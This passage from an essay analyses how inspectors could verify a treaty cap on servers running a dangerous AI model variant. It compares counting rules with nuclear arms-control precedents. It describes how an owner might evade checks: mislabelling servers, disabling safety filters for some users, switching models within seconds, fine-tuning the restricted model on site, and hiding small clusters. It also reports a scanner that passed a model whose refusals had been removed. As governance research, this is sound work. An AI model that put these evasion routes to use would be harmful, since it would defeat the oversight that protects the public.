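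**Discount.** If each server running S or Q counts as 0.1, the total is 160. The owner could expand S and Q from 1,200 servers to 4,600 before reaching the cap. It could also give up ten servers running S to add one running R. New START allowed similar trades by giving each side "the right to determine for itself the composition and structure" of its forces (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

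Inspectors now have to confirm the origin and safeguard claims for 1,200 servers as well as the total, because a false label lowers the owner's count by 0.9 per server. But the rule also gives owners a reason to adopt safeguards, since replacing R with S lowers the count by the same amount.

The weight of 0.1 is arbitrary, but the two states could base it on the inspectors' uncertainty. If inspectors cannot rule out that one in ten of the servers declared as S or Q is really running R, a weight of 0.1 adds 120 to the count, which is the number of R servers they might have missed. Better checks would justify a lower weight, so the owner would have a reason to help improve them. Cutting the uncertainty to one in twenty would free 60 units. There are no figures yet for how often a hostile state would succeed in passing off R servers as S or Q, but testing may produce some. amodo describes a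 test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the failures too.

**Counting only R** gives a count of 40 and leaves S and Q unlimited, as the agreement intended. This rule is the best for an honest owner and the most demanding for the inspector, who has to distinguish each exempt server from one running R. It also gives an owner the most to gain from cheating, a full unit per server.

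In principle, exempting models with safeguards gives owners the strongest reason to keep the safeguards. In practice, an owner only needs evidence of safeguards that the inspector accepts. The scanner in Messenger passed a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests, and the paper leaves detecting such changes as an open problem. An exemption based on that scan alone would reward owners for passing it, even if their models had lost their safeguards.

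If the owner switches 500 servers from S to R and declares the change, the discounted count and the R-only count both exceed the cap. If it doesn't declare the change, the declared counts stay at 160 and 40, even though 500 of the 1,200 servers declared as S or Q would be running R. Checking five of those 1,200 servers at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one false label, assuming that a check recognises R and happens while R is running.

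Using the sum also means assuming that harm is proportional to the number counted, which is closer to true for warheads than for servers. Twice as many warheads can destroy roughly twice as many targets, but one server running R that finds a serious flaw in widely used software could do more harm than 499 that find nothing. A cap on servers therefore limits how much work R can do at once, but not how dangerous a single result could be.

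### A separate condition for filters

A server running S should get a low counting weight only while its filters are on, and checking S's model weights won't show whether they are. The agreement would therefore need to count a server as S only if its model and its filters both match the declaration, and as R otherwise.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version of this called controlled deployment. Devices attached to the chips would let a model trained with more than a set amount of compute run only with particular safeguards in place. This would prevent violations, so nobody would need to catch them afterwards. The difficulty is political, since whoever sets the devices' rules could also easily control what else the chips do.

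The two states must also decide how to count a server that filters some users and not others. Suppose the owner turns off the filters for 2% of S's users, whose requests go to all 900 servers. If the agreement counts by share of traffic, those requests count as 18 servers, and the R-only count rises from 40 to 58. If one unfiltered request makes a whole server count as R for the month, the count rises to 940, nearly twice the cap.

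The strict version is probably better, though it looks absurd at first. An honest owner could move the exempt users onto 18 dedicated servers, and its count would be 58 under either version. Inspectors would then know where to expect unfiltered requests, and a single one anywhere else would be a violation. Under the traffic version, they would have to estimate a percentage across the whole fleet and argue about it.

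### Switching speed and warning time

Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who held that inspectors should detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively", even if they miss smaller ones. By this standard, an owner who declares 499 servers of R and hides two more has broken the agreement, but the violation is too small to matter much. Five hundred hidden servers would matter, so inspectors need to know how quickly an owner could deploy that many.

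The US Air Force took about two years to convert 41 B-52Hs, and reversing the work would also mean bringing aircraft into a workshop one after another. Changing a model is much faster. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which a server can read from its own drive in 40 seconds at five gigabytes a second, and all 500 servers could do this at the same time. If R is an add-on file 1% the size of S, each server needs less than a second to load it, and turning off a filter is a change of settings.

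Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, shows how much more time a hardware limit can give. In Finke's scenario, a country outside an agreement that caps training compute has acquired enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving the agreement, because the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. About seven in ten of the notice periods in 86 existing agreements are longer than this. Under the cap on R, the data centre is already built and the chips are installed, so there is no four-month construction delay.

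A notice period could still be useful because it would make cheating much simpler to prove. START II required 90 days' notice before a bomber returned to its nuclear role, and the agreement could require the same before the owner moves a server from S to R. A cheat would not give notice, and satellites could not see the switch as they could see aircraft or weapons being moved. But a single answer from R on a server without notice would be a violation, whatever the total. Baker and colleagues similarly note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, even if nobody can show the reason for it.

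Visits at New START's pace would be almost useless. If inspectors could take an instant reading of every server at 18 random moments a year, and the owner ran R for eight hours one night, the chance of a reading during those hours would be 1.6%. Raising it to 95% would take about 3,300 readings a year, or nine a day. Advance notice would make detection even less likely, because New START's 32 hours would be enough time to reload S more than 2,000 times.

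Replay verification avoids this problem because it checks a record of past work. A bomber leaves no record of what it carried last week, but a server can log every answer, and its owner cannot alter the log without detection after handing over its hash. Inspectors can then sample the whole week's answers later. Sampling more often only shortens the delay before they detect cheating. That delay can still matter. If each server produces 10,000 answers in 50 minutes, as in an earlier example, 500 servers running R would produce 144 million answers in a day. A daily check might expose the cheating with near certainty but only after the damage was done, which Daley would call "information, not a warning".

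The agreement would have to slow the switch to provide a real warning. The owner could keep R in separate buildings, much as nuclear and non-nuclear bombers were normally kept at separate bases under New START. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to stop weights from leaving a data centre, but the owner could bypass security run by its own employees, so the inspector would need its own record of what enters the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes network taps that would provide this record, which would let the inspector challenge the arrival of R's weights.

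Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the data connection of each group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can handle text but cannot join a large training run. This limit would also delay new weights. At one megabyte a second, 200 gigabytes would take 2.3 days to arrive, but a two-gigabyte add-on file would take only 33 minutes. The owner might not need to send anything, because R could be made on site from the S already there. The light fine-tuning discussed earlier, at 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, would take eight H100s about half an hour at 40% of their top speed, although a model this size might need more chips for their memory.

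A rule can require months of notice before a server switches from S to R, but the switch itself takes perhaps an hour. This is a reason not to give S a weight of zero, since any server running S could soon be running R. The longer inspectors would take to detect the switch, the closer the weight should be to 1.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails, and where AI is easier

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI systems with the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles. Inspectors could measure the missiles, and could also tell them apart with a neutron detector because their warheads were arranged differently. Trained experts on both sides could check the reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no equivalent measurement can reveal harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens, and that methods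 for interpreting a model's internals are not mature enough to convince everyone.

Elimination is also harder to verify for AI models. A government can show that it has destroyed a bomber by cutting it up and leaving the pieces out for satellites to photograph. Deleting R doesn't show that every copy is gone, because one may survive on a drive in someone's desk. An AI agreement can therefore reasonably count the servers that run R, but not the existing copies of R.

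AI also changes faster than treaties. START I could list missile types by name because each stayed in service for decades. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by November. A list of variants and their weights would be out of date before most parliaments had ratified it, so the parties would need a standing procedure for adding new ones. The sensible default would be to count a new variant as R until it had gone through that procedure.

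The critic of *AI 2040* raises a related problem in the discussion below the critique. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch and each side knows that the other can see it, but a dangerous development in AI might show up only as a disagreement among experts.

In other respects, a model is easier to verify than any weapon, because a hash computed from its weights must match the declared one exactly. New START's inspectors accepted a missile whose measurements were within 3% of the declared figures, and the missile's owner assigned its serial number.

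Exact copying makes R so hard to eliminate, but it also makes S much easier to test. A flight test uses up the missile, and the other side has to assume that the next one off the production line is the same. Two servers with the same hash for S have the same weights, so if they also run the same software, settings and filters, inspectors can apply what they learn from one to the other. They can also run tests that alter or ruin a copy and still have the original. SALT II's assumption that one test represents a whole type was useful but not strictly true for missiles, and it is close to literally true for identical copies of a model.

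Shang and Chen (2026) propose a further check that has no counterpart in the treaties. The owner would produce a cryptographic certificate showing that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base only within limits set by policy. It is as if the Air Force could prove, without opening a B-52, that it had changed only the agreed wires. The policy would have to limit more than the size of the change, though, because R may be closer to S than Q is.

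Knowing a file's exact identity helps only if inspectors can tie that file to the server running the model. Attestation is meant to do this, but it is vulnerable to physical attack, and *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions are mostly unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. For those models, inspectors would have to rely on replay.

### Counting chips or training compute instead

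The simplest option is not to count variants. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty on that basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise allow more capable models within the training limits. People could keep using existing AI, and the treaty would presumably treat S and R alike.

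The best argument for this approach is that an owner can't change the count in 40 seconds. Loading another file doesn't alter the number of chips, so false labels are as pointless as under a type rule. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists two other advantages: compute is measurable, and only a few companies have much of it. The supply chain is even more concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

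A large training run also gives inspectors months to notice it before there is a finished model to misuse. Spreading the run over many small sites is still difficult, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale. Counting chips doesn't require access to anyone's model weights. That may matter a lot politically, since the Alva Myrdal Centre concludes from arms control data that rules based on what an AI system can do are most feasible when the checks are fairly light.

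The argument against a cap on chips is that the number of chips has little to do with the danger the two states set out to limit. R already exists, so making another copy takes no training, and making a new R from S takes about 1/1,700 of the compute at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. A cap would also treat a server that helps a hospital the same as one that writes attack code. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, argues more generally that totals such as a model's training compute, or the split between training and inference, are too coarse to rule out covert development or deployment.

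The thresholds also become less reliable over time. Daley, who defends monitoring training compute for now, warns that more efficient methods could let a permitted training run produce what the limit was meant to prevent, and that a model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without new training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that models well below the usual thresholds can be dangerous. Lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

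The chip count is also incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It estimates that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for. The owner's 40 servers of R need only 320 chips. Satellites won't find a site that small either. A program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones.

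The best thing to count depends on the agreement's purpose. Training compute is better for an agreement to slow the creation of more powerful models, because training is a large activity and counting it gives early warning. Counting chips would not be enough to enforce a cap on R, but inspectors could not check the completeness claim without counting them.

The two states could also nest one limit inside another, as SALT II did. They might allow 1,500 servers in total, of which no more than 500 could run R. The present fleet would fit, with room for 260 more servers. Inspectors could check the outer limit by counting hardware and the inner one with replay and tests of the safeguards. If the owner fooled all those tests, it could run R on at most the 1,500 declared servers plus any it had hidden. However, S would no longer be unlimited, so the two governments would have to raise the outer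 limit whenever their hospitals and businesses needed more servers.
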